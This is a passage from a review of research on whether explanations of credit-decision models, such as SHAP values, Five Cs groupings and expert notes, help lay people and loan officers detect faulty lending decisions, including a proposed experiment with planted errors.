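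The studies also used different kinds of errors. The FCA team constructed its wrong refusals so that something in the profile stood out, such as an income of £180,000. Between 31% and 77% of people challenged the two logic errors. Cau and Spano used real loan requests that their model had misjudged, and people went against the wrong advice only 23% of the time. Such requests may mislead both models and people because the application looks typical of one outcome but the recorded outcome was the other. An explanation can hardly help if the application lacks the information that would settle the case.

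The studies agree more closely about readers' opinions, which seem to be a poor guide to which explanations help. The FCA's participants were most satisfied with the amount of information when they saw the rule, but they also caught the fewest logic errors with it. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts, although the evidence that counterfactuals helped them is stronger. A lender that chose the refusal letter customers found clearest could therefore choose the one that makes bad decisions hardest to challenge.

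## Does adding expert knowledge to an explanation improve checking?

Lay people who review a credit decision usually have to rely on their own idea of what a lender should consider. A credit specialist's view might help them notice flawed reasoning. The best evidence for this is a small investing experiment in which people with access to expert knowledge relied less on an AI assistant when it was wrong. It is unclear whether they also invested better. No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations grouped under the Five Cs help people find planted logic errors.

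### Three ways to add expert knowledge

| Change | What Ruth's loan officer might see | What it should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge beside the explanation | "Postcode +0.9", with a note that specialists expect location to have no effect | Finding logic errors, because the officer has a standard to compare the explanation with |
| An explanation written in expert concepts | "Character +0.8, capacity +0.7" in place of the features | Speed, because the officer has fewer items to read and already knows the headings |
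| Features that people understand | "Share of card limits in use: 85%" in place of a technical index | Finding data errors, because the officer knows which fact to look up |

A note from specialists helps people check only the features it covers, and the specialists may be wrong. Adding features together into group totals can hide which one is at fault. A feature such as a postcode can also be easy to understand without being a good reason to refuse credit.

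Notes seem the most promising of the three for catching logic errors. If people in the FCA experiment missed these errors because they checked only whether the lender had followed its rule, a note could prompt them to ask whether the rule makes sense.

### An investing experiment with conflicting results

In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Dikmen used work domain analysis to find credit knowledge that explanations lacked, then ran two experiments. In one, an online study of 100 participants' views of AI in credit approval, adding domain knowledge to the explanations improved those views in some respects, though context also mattered. But people can think better of a system without catching more of its mistakes, and a good opinion of it could even make them less careful.

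The other experiment studied something much closer to checking. Sixty people used an AI assistant to make investments in a simulator of peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals invest in loans to other individuals. Some could consult expert knowledge on a separate display, some had an assistant with the knowledge built in, and the rest had no access to it. People with access relied less on the assistant when it was wrong.

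Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, report the same effect on reliance in what appears to be the same experiment. Burns supervised the thesis. But the abstracts of the two works disagree about the other results:

| | Journal article | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on wrong advice | Lower with expert knowledge | Lower with expert knowledge |
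| Investing performance | Unaffected overall | Better with expert knowledge |
| Opinion of the AI | Less trust with expert knowledge | Limited effect |

The abstracts contain no figures that would resolve the discrepancy. The researchers may have measured performance differently or compared different groups. For example, people with expert knowledge might have made better choices on average without earning significantly more. Until the discrepancy is explained, it is safest to treat the effect on performance as unknown.

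The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. If Dikmen's groups were equal in size, 40 people had expert knowledge and 20 didn't. That comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a change in what people read. It would usually miss a smaller improvement.

People can also rely less on wrong advice without making better decisions overall. Suppose the assistant is wrong about one loan in five, and expert knowledge lowers reliance on its wrong advice from 75% to 50%. This prevents mistakes in 5% of all decisions (0.2 × 0.25). If reliance on correct advice also falls, from 80% to about 74%, the new mistakes cancel the gain (0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.05). The abstracts mention only reliance on wrong advice, so this could have happened.

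### Was it the knowledge or just more information?

The participants with expert knowledge had something to consult besides the assistant, and that alone may have made them less dependent on it. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes an experiment in which some people saw a second opinion from their peers as well as an AI model's prediction. The peers agreed with the model on 77%, 51% or 30% of tasks, depending on the group. In all three groups, people relied on the model less than people without a second opinion did, whether the model was right or wrong.

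Expert knowledge may have a more selective effect than a peer's opinion because it can give people a reason to reject particular advice. To show this, researchers would need a comparison group that reads an equally long text that is useless for judging the loan. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* describes only conditions with and without domain knowledge, so its results can't separate the effect of the knowledge from the effect of reading more.

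People can reject some wrong advice using only the loan application. In the lending study in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones even without an explanation, and they didn't need expertise in lending to do so. Expert knowledge therefore improves checking only if it widens the gap between how often people reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

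### The cost of learning new concepts

An explanation written in expert concepts may be shorter, but readers need to know what the concepts mean. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how long people take to use concepts they have just learned. Participants read rules about an alien's preferences and checked whether a recommended meal or medicine was consistent with those rules. One set of rules defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and used the word in a later rule. Other versions used the full phrase in place of the new word.

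Lage and colleagues ran a larger version in 2019 and added questions about predictions and counterfactuals. The table covers only the experiments that varied the number of concepts, and its times are for correct answers.

| | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 77 | 73 | 62 | 55 |
| Extra time per new concept | 8.4 s | 4.6 s | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
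| Extra time when the rules named the concepts | 15.3 s | 11.8 s | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| Accuracy with more concepts | No significant change | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |

People were slower with named concepts, though both teams had expected them to save time. This is partly because each definition added a line to the rules, for an average of three extra lines. In the 2019 experiments, each extra line took people only about one second, so length explains roughly three of the 8 to 13 seconds of delay. In 2018, each extra line took more than three seconds, so length could explain most of the delay. Looking up a definition and returning to the rule may account for the rest.

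The teams told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, so harder rules probably made people slower rather than less accurate. They also excluded anyone who did badly on the practice questions, which left only 117 of the 300 people recruited for the 2019 experiments on concepts. Less careful readers might well have made more mistakes.

The settings were invented, whereas a loan officer already knows the word "capacity", so the delay would probably be shorter in lending. Lage and colleagues leave the effect of familiarity to future research. But a familiar word can also mislead. Islam, Bundy and colleagues describe capacity as the volatility of a borrower's earnings, while Capital One's guide focuses on debt payments as a share of income. An officer who assumed the usual meaning could read the explanation quickly and misunderstand it. Ruth may never have heard the word used in this sense.

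The experiments also couldn't test whether people notice bad rules. Lage and colleagues say future work needs to connect such tasks to finding errors.

### Choosing features that people understand

The newest of these studies, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, October 2026), changed the model's inputs. It used two datasets, one about telephone customers who might switch provider and one about whether people smoke. About 30 people rated each feature on a questionnaire, and the average was the feature's understandability score on a scale from 1 to 5.

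The team then built two random forests for each dataset. One used the five most informative features. The other used the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most informative. In the smoking data, this replaced two blood-test measurements with age and weight. Software turned the models' SHAP values into short texts, such as a prediction that a customer would leave because of a month-to-month contract and above-average charges.

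Fifty-nine people rated explanations on ten statements, for a total score between 10 and 50. Another 60 saw pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better.

| | Telephone customers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability: informative features → understandable features | 3.96 → 4.16 | 3.54 → 3.79 |
| Balanced accuracy: informative → understandable | 75.35% → 75.25% | 75.40% → 75.54% |
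| Gain in rated quality, out of 50 | 1.03 (p = 0.17) | 0.08 (p = 0.85) |
| Choices favouring understandable features | 185 of 300 | 200 of 300 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of cases that a model classifies correctly in each of the two outcome classes. Choosing more understandable features hardly affected it. But using only five features lowered it in the smoking data, where a model with all 24 features averaged 83.1%. So a lender that has already decided to use five features may be able to choose clearer ones with little further loss of accuracy.

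People preferred the explanations with clearer features, and this preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but rated quality didn't change significantly. The team analysed only the total score, so the results don't show whether a particular quality, such as clarity or usefulness, improved. Rossberg and colleagues note that the rating scale lacks formal validation and that the sample was small. The two sets of explanations also shared two or three of their five features, which left less room for a difference.

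One of the ten statements is that the explanation makes people believe the model will be accurate for all reasonable inputs. A participant who noticed a faulty reason should disagree, which would lower the explanation's score even though it had helped the participant notice the fault. Rossberg and colleagues recommend measuring objective comprehension in future, but a test of checking would also need to include faulty decisions.

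The understandability questionnaire has a similar problem. The paper's credit score example has five statements about understanding the feature and three about whether it is important, fair and suitable for the prediction. Suppose people give Ruth's postcode 5 on each statement about understanding and 1 on the other three. The postcode's average is 3.5. If they give debt-to-income 3 on each statement about understanding and 4 on the rest, its average is about 3.4. The selection method would then rank the postcode higher, although people consider it unfair. A lender using this method should score understanding and fairness separately.

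### The missing test of the Five Cs

Of the experiments that tried one of the three changes, only the investing simulator measured how people responded to wrong advice. Dikmen's credit-approval study and Rossberg and colleagues' evaluation collected opinions, and the alien experiments mainly measured how quickly people could apply rules.

Islam and colleagues compared original features with features based on the Five Cs, but they scored them with their formula instead of testing them with people. A selection of original features that matched the Five Cs scored 0.25, close to the 0.27 for the five constructed features. Since the formula mostly counts items, the scores can't show whether a loan officer would find more errors with one set than the other.

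*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) comes closer in one respect, because people used its explanations. In its user study, 30 data scientists saw a loan applicant's 22 financial features and an explanation based on four clusters of similar applicants in the training data. They then made predictions, and the results favoured the paper's method over two others. But the Five Cs group features rather than applicants, and the study didn't ask participants to check the classifier's reasoning.

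*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) also argues that explanations of tabular data should use concepts instead of single features. It defines a concept as a combination of feature values that the model treats as a unit, so "high card use with a recent missed payment" is a concept only if the model responds to the combination. Ruth's model doesn't, because it adds the same 0.8 for card use with or without a recent missed payment. The Five Cs come from lenders, so a model may not treat any of them as a unit.

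According to the paper, a discovered concept validates the model's reasoning if it matches domain expertise. That claim is too strong, because a model can agree with experts about a concept and still use proxies or start from the wrong base. The definition is still useful because it suggests that, before presenting "capacity" as a reason for a decision, a lender should check whether the model uses capacity as a unit or the software has just added up separate effects.

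### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would keep the model and applicants the same and change only the explanation. This is possible because feature attributions can be added up by group. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that the totals still account for the whole prediction if every feature belongs to exactly one group. Participants could therefore see the same decision explained by individual features, by a total for each of the Five Cs, or by those totals with the features listed underneath.

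Each of the three explanations would come with no note, a note stating what credit specialists expect, or a neutral note of the same length on a topic such as how credit bureaus collect data. This makes nine groups. A tenth group would see only the application and the decision. Testing clearer features would need a separate experiment, because choosing different features changes the model. Researchers could instead compare plain and technical names for the same features.

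Each person might review 32 decisions, of which 20 are correct, eight contain logic errors and four contain data errors. A panel of credit specialists with no other part in the study should agree on these labels beforehand. The correct decisions should include refusals of borderline applicants, so that people can't score well by challenging every refusal that looks close.

The planted errors should include some that grouping hides and some that it might make easier to see. Ruth's application could provide several:

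| Planted error | In the list of features | In the Five Cs totals |
|---|---|---|
| Her postcode counts against her | "Postcode +0.9" | Part of "conditions" |
| The model treats high income as risky | "Income +0.5", though her income is above average | Capacity looks worse, for no visible reason |
| The model ignores her savings | "Savings 0", one of eight items | "Capital 0", one of five items |
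| The lender recorded a missed payment that never happened | "Missed payment +1.1" | Part of "character" |

The specialists' note should cover only half of the logic errors. If it warned people about postcodes and every logic error involved a postcode, the experiment would mostly test whether people had read the note. The other half of the errors would show whether the note makes people think more critically about the model in general.

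The order of the cases should vary too. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), people reviewed an image classifier that made its errors either early or late. Early errors gave people with domain knowledge a bad first impression, which lowered their trust for the rest of the session. If the faulty decisions all came first, loan officers might challenge later decisions only because they had stopped trusting the model.

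Participants would accept or challenge each decision and, if they challenged it, identify the fault. The main outcome would be sensitivity (d′) to logic errors, with data errors analysed separately. The researchers should also report the criterion, the time per decision and the share of challenges that identified the right fault. Different explanations of a benefit would then predict different results:

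| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The specialists' note raises sensitivity more than the neutral note | Expert knowledge helps |
| Both notes raise sensitivity equally | Having more to read makes people more careful |
| Both notes increase challenges, but sensitivity stays the same | The notes make people more suspicious in general |
| The specialists' note helps only with errors it covers | People use it as a checklist |
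| Totals with features raise sensitivity more than features alone | The Five Cs help people organise the reasons |
| Totals alone do worse than features alone on the postcode error | Grouping hides what people need to see |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of logic errors that people challenge, the experiment would need about 385 independent judgements per group. Each person judges eight decisions with logic errors, but one person's answers tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.2, eight answers provide as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.2), or about 3.3, independent ones. Each group would then need about 116 people, or about 1,160 across all ten groups.

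That is far fewer than in the FCA experiment, but loan officers are much harder to recruit than lay people. A version for them could therefore compare just two explanations, features alone and totals with features, and would need about 230 officers.

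## How professionals use explanations of model predictions

Loan officers already have views about what should count in a credit decision, so they may not need to be told that a postcode shouldn't. But they might need to see a model's reasons before they can use those views to catch its mistakes. In a field experiment at a microlender, evaluators who saw the reasons overruled the model about as often as those who didn't, but they chose better cases to overrule. In other experiments, though, professionals who saw an unexpected reason tended to doubt themselves, or learned mainly what fitted their existing beliefs.

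### Reacting to a surprising reason

An officer who reads Ruth's explanation can compare the model's weights with their own. The missed payment, at +1.1, is no surprise. The postcode is, because the officer would have given it no weight and the model gives it +0.9. Whether the officer's reaction helps depends on who is right:

| Officer's reaction | If the model is wrong to count the postcode | If the model is right to count it |
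|---|---|---|
| Distrusts the model and overrules it | Corrects the refusal | Makes a loan that is too risky |
| Starts counting postcodes too | Repeats the model's mistake elsewhere | Learns something useful |
| Doubts their own judgement and defers to the model | Lets a wrong refusal stand | Avoids a mistake |
| Ignores the difference | Misses a warning | Misses a chance to learn |

The explanation tells the officer that the two views differ, but not which one is correct.

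### Doubting oneself

*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which explanations gave professionals a more accurate sense of their own ability. Participants decided, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI system, without seeing the system's prediction. About half had first seen charts of how each feature generally affected the system's predictions, along with three explained examples.

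| | Apartment prices (not credit) | Loan repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 149 German estate agents | 152 finance and insurance workers, after exclusions |
| Task | Predict the listing prices of four apartments | Predict whether 30 past LendingClub borrowers repaid |
| Overconfidence, without → with explanations | 43.3 → 29.3 points | 11.8 → 4.2 points |
| Cases delegated | 41% → 54% | 53.5% → 59.1% |
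| Result, including delegated cases | Average error €335,426 → €183,929 | 63.2% → 66.0% correct |

Overconfidence is the share of predictions people expected to get right minus the share they got right. Without explanations, the estate agents expected 54% of their predictions to fall within 10% of the listing price, but only 11% did. With explanations, they expected 44% and achieved 14%. The small rise in accuracy could easily be chance, so they became less overconfident mainly because they expected less of themselves. They then delegated more of the apartments they would have priced badly.

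In the loan experiment, researchers sorted loans into hard and easy based on how accurately an earlier group had judged them without AI. On the hard loans, which that group got right 46% of the time, explanations lowered people's confidence from 67.5% to 61.0%. On the easy loans, which the group got right 80.5% of the time, explanations lowered confidence from 69.8% to 66.2%. People were already underconfident on the easy loans, and explanations made this slightly worse.

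Participants also rated how similar the system's approach was to their own. Explanations clearly lowered confidence only among those who saw relatively little similarity. This fits the idea that a surprising reason causes self-doubt, but the researchers didn't control who was surprised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Doubting themselves helped the estate agents because the system was much more accurate than they were. When it priced every apartment alone, its average error was €113,524, well below the error when the agents divided the work with it. A loan officer who reacted the same way to a faulty model could make worse decisions. If the officer saw +0.9 for a postcode, they might decide that they had underestimated the importance of postcodes and leave such cases to the model. The experiments couldn't reveal this harm because participants never saw a prediction that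 they could reject. Explanations didn't significantly change people's overall estimate of the system's accuracy in either experiment, so surprising explanations led people to doubt themselves rather than the system.

### Learning what already fits

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested 153 German real estate experts for confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it supports an existing belief. This experiment wasn't about credit either. The experts first stated how much they thought an apartment's city, a balcony and the district's share of Green voters each added to its price per square metre. They then priced eight apartments with no help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values, and stated their beliefs again.

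Beliefs changed by an average of €299 among experts who saw explanations, compared with about €165 in each of the other groups. Predictions alone apparently taught the experts nothing about the three characteristics. The team describes learning from an explanation as a weighted average:

new belief = *a* × old belief + (1 − *a*) × explanation

An expert with *a* = 1 ignores the explanation, and one with *a* = 0 adopts it completely. The team used a regression to estimate how strongly explanations pulled on beliefs, counting an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as the old belief. The coefficients work out as follows:

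| Confidence in the old belief | Pull of a contradicting explanation | Pull of a confirming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The difference in the low-confidence row is not statistically significant. Confident experts learned as much as unsure ones from explanations that agreed with them, but much less from those that didn't.

Bauer and colleagues argue that a rational learner would give an explanation the same weight whether it confirms or contradicts their beliefs. That is true if the learner knows how reliable the explanation is, but someone who doesn't know can reasonably treat a conflict with a well-founded belief as evidence against the model. The regression measures how far beliefs moved, so it can't separate such suspicion from bias.

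Experts also applied what they had learned from explanations where it might not hold. The explanations covered Frankfurt and Cologne, where prices were higher in districts with more Green voters. The experts then priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a midsize eastern German city with a very different market. Those who had seen explanations put it at €3,140 per square metre on average if the district had few Green voters and €6,092 if it had many. Those who had seen only predictions put it at €5,141 and €4,600 respectively. Each average comes from about 25 people at most, and the groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly. Still, a loan officer who learns something from a model for car loans might apply it to small business loans without checking whether it holds there.

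### One bad item against a good total

Bauer and colleagues also ran an investment game with 607 lay people. The game resembles lending but involved no real credit applications. Participants could keep ten units of money or invest them with a "borrower". If they invested, they ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. They saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and a model's prediction. Bauer and colleagues report that the model was correct for 69.8% of the borrowers. Of the participants, 301 also saw LIME explanations and 306 didn't.

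People with explanations made the right choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those with predictions alone. The harm occurred mainly in decisions about very competitive borrowers. Participants already thought such borrowers were less likely to repay, and the explanations showed that competitiveness counted against them. When the model still predicted repayment, people with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those with predictions alone.

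In these cases, the two groups were right 53.5% and 78.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as they followed the model. The model must therefore have been right about nearly all of these borrowers, and nearly every refusal was a mistake. People let one unfavourable item outweigh a favourable total that already included it. Loan officers could make the same mistake with an applicant whom a model approves despite a missed payment. The explanation would show "+1.1" for the missed payment, and an officer who already worries about missed payments might count it twice.

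### Loan evaluators at a microlender

The most relevant evidence comes from a field experiment with evaluators at a large Asian microloan company, which Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang report in *1 + 1 > 2?*. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had, whether they worked with a model and whether they saw its explanations. *Better together* (2025), a news article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Lu's university, gives some of the results. The smaller information set had 12 items, such as income and payment history at other microlenders. The larger set added 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and visits to entertainment venues.

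| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, larger set | 10.6% |
| Model alone, larger set | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the model and its explanations, larger set | 3.1% |

Evaluators improved on the model when they had both the extra information and the explanations, but not when they had only one of them. Lu and Zhang conclude that the combination made evaluators rethink, and that they connected unfamiliar features with overlooked ones. For example, the model relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, and the evaluators' rethinking reduced the resulting gender bias.

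The large fall in the default rate, from 5.2% to 3.1%, doesn't by itself show that evaluators caught the model's mistakes. Suppose a model approves 600 applicants, of whom 31 would default. Evaluators then refuse 100 of the 600, including 16 who would default. The default rate falls to 15 in 500, or 3%, but 84 of the 100 refused applicants would have repaid. The lender might have done equally well by making the model's threshold stricter, so a fair comparison would hold the approval rate constant.

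Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, looked more closely at when evaluators overrule a model. Their field experiment also varied the amount of information and whether evaluators saw the model's reasons. People and the model together made better decisions than either did alone. The two papers have similar designs and share two researchers, so they may not be independent evidence.

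Evaluators disagreed with the model more when they assessed applicants differently from it, but this didn't improve the results. They also disagreed when the model's reasoning seemed self-contradictory, and this did help them overrule it in the right cases. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview, Lu describes self-contradiction as highlighted factors that appear inconsistent with one another, as might happen when the model refuses an applicant but most of the highlighted factors are favourable. Lu says that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the model's reasons didn't substantially increase how often they overruled it, but it made them more selective. They refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more risky ones.

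This is the best evidence so far that explanations help professionals check credit decisions. It also suggests that disagreement with an evaluator's own view is weak evidence that the model is wrong, at least when correctness is judged by repayment. Ruth's three largest factors all count against her, so they are consistent with her refusal. An officer could object only by arguing that postcodes shouldn't count.

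Officers may also help because they know things the model doesn't. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose loan officers make decisions based on AI recommendations. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. The result concerns recommendations, not explanations, but it suggests that it could be useful for an explanation to list what the model didn't consider, so that Ruth's officer would know to ask about her job.

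### Seven loan officers in Malta

In *An Explanation Framework for Interpretable Credit Scoring*, Demajo, Vella and Dingli (2021) interviewed seven loan and risk officers at banks in Malta about explanations, for about an hour each. The officers saw three explanations of an XGBoost model trained on the HELOC data: a small decision tree summarising the whole model, a rule for one applicant, and two similar past applicants.

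| | Decision tree | Rule | Similar applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who agreed with the model's decision | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| How well it clarified the prediction, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Officers who found it detailed enough | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | Not reported |

Loan officers gave a low rating to explanations that showed similar applicants, although earlier research had suggested they would prefer them. Two officers objected to comparing applicants at all, on the grounds that every case is different. The sample is too small to settle the question, but a designer could easily miss this objection.

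Demajo and colleagues treat the seven officers' unanimous agreement as evidence that the explanations were correct and easy to understand. Officers who accepted whatever the model decided would have produced the same result. The officers also knew little about the dataset, which made it harder for them to object. Unanimous agreement among seven people is also weak evidence that agreement is high in general. If each officer had an 80% chance of agreeing, all seven would still agree 21% of the time.

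The team also reports that the explanations increased trust by 74–77%, but it did not measure trust before and after officers saw them. Instead, officers rated how much their trust had increased, and the percentages are their total scores of 26 or 27 points out of a possible 35. The average rating was about 3.8 out of 5.

The original rules averaged 35 conditions, so the team shortened them to about four while making sure that each still held for its applicant. The team then scored the rules as 100% complete because each matched its own applicant's prediction, but this score doesn't measure a rule's precision among other applicants.

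### The outcomes that lenders never see

Repayment can provide an independent test of whether an officer was right to overrule a model only when the lender makes the loan. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a registered trial scheduled for September 2025 to September 2026, gives an AI assistant to loan officers whose staff number ends in an odd digit. Its main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans. With these outcomes, the trial can measure whether officers with the assistant make safer loans, but not whether they reject more applicants who would have repaid.

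The gap matters most for wrong refusals. Suppose a model recommends refusing 400 applicants, and officers approve 50 of them anyway, of whom 45 repay. The officers seem to have judged those 50 well, but their hit rate, the share of wrong refusals they caught, is unknown because nobody knows how many of the other 350 applicants would have repaid. It could be anywhere from 11% (45/395), if all of them would have, to 100%, if none would have.

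The lender could find out more by lending to a random 35 of the 350. If 21 of them repaid, about 210 of the 350 would probably have repaid, and the hit rate would be 45/255, or about 18%. Sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 14% to 23% for the hit rate, and the lender would have to accept 14 defaults. Lu's statement that evaluators reduced wrongful refusals depends on such information, but Lu doesn't explain in the interview how the team obtained it.

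The loan experiment in *Knowing (Not) to Know* used only loans whose outcomes were known. But LendingClub had approved all of those borrowers, so professionals might perform differently on applicants a lender would normally refuse. Half of the loans had defaulted, compared with 12.8% at the microlender before it used AI.

### When experts set the standard

When researchers lack outcome data, they can ask experts which decisions are right, but the test is circular if the people being tested are similar experts. Loan officers would score well if they shared their profession's mistakes, and badly if they had learned something true from the model. The apartment studies have a mild version of this problem because their models learned from listing prices rather than sale prices, so an "accurate" estate agent may simply think like others in the trade.

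When an expert and a model disagree, the expert may be wrong. In a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that an algorithm's underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting, though the two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. An algorithm that is better on average can still be wrong about a particular feature, but a loan officer's objection to that feature needs some support beyond personal experience.

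Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by planting errors, as in the Five Cs experiment, because they then know the right answer in advance and no lender has to make a risky loan to find it. Model validators would be obvious participants, but none of these experiments tested them. For a fault like Ruth's postcode, researchers would have to take the right answer from the law or the lender's written policy.
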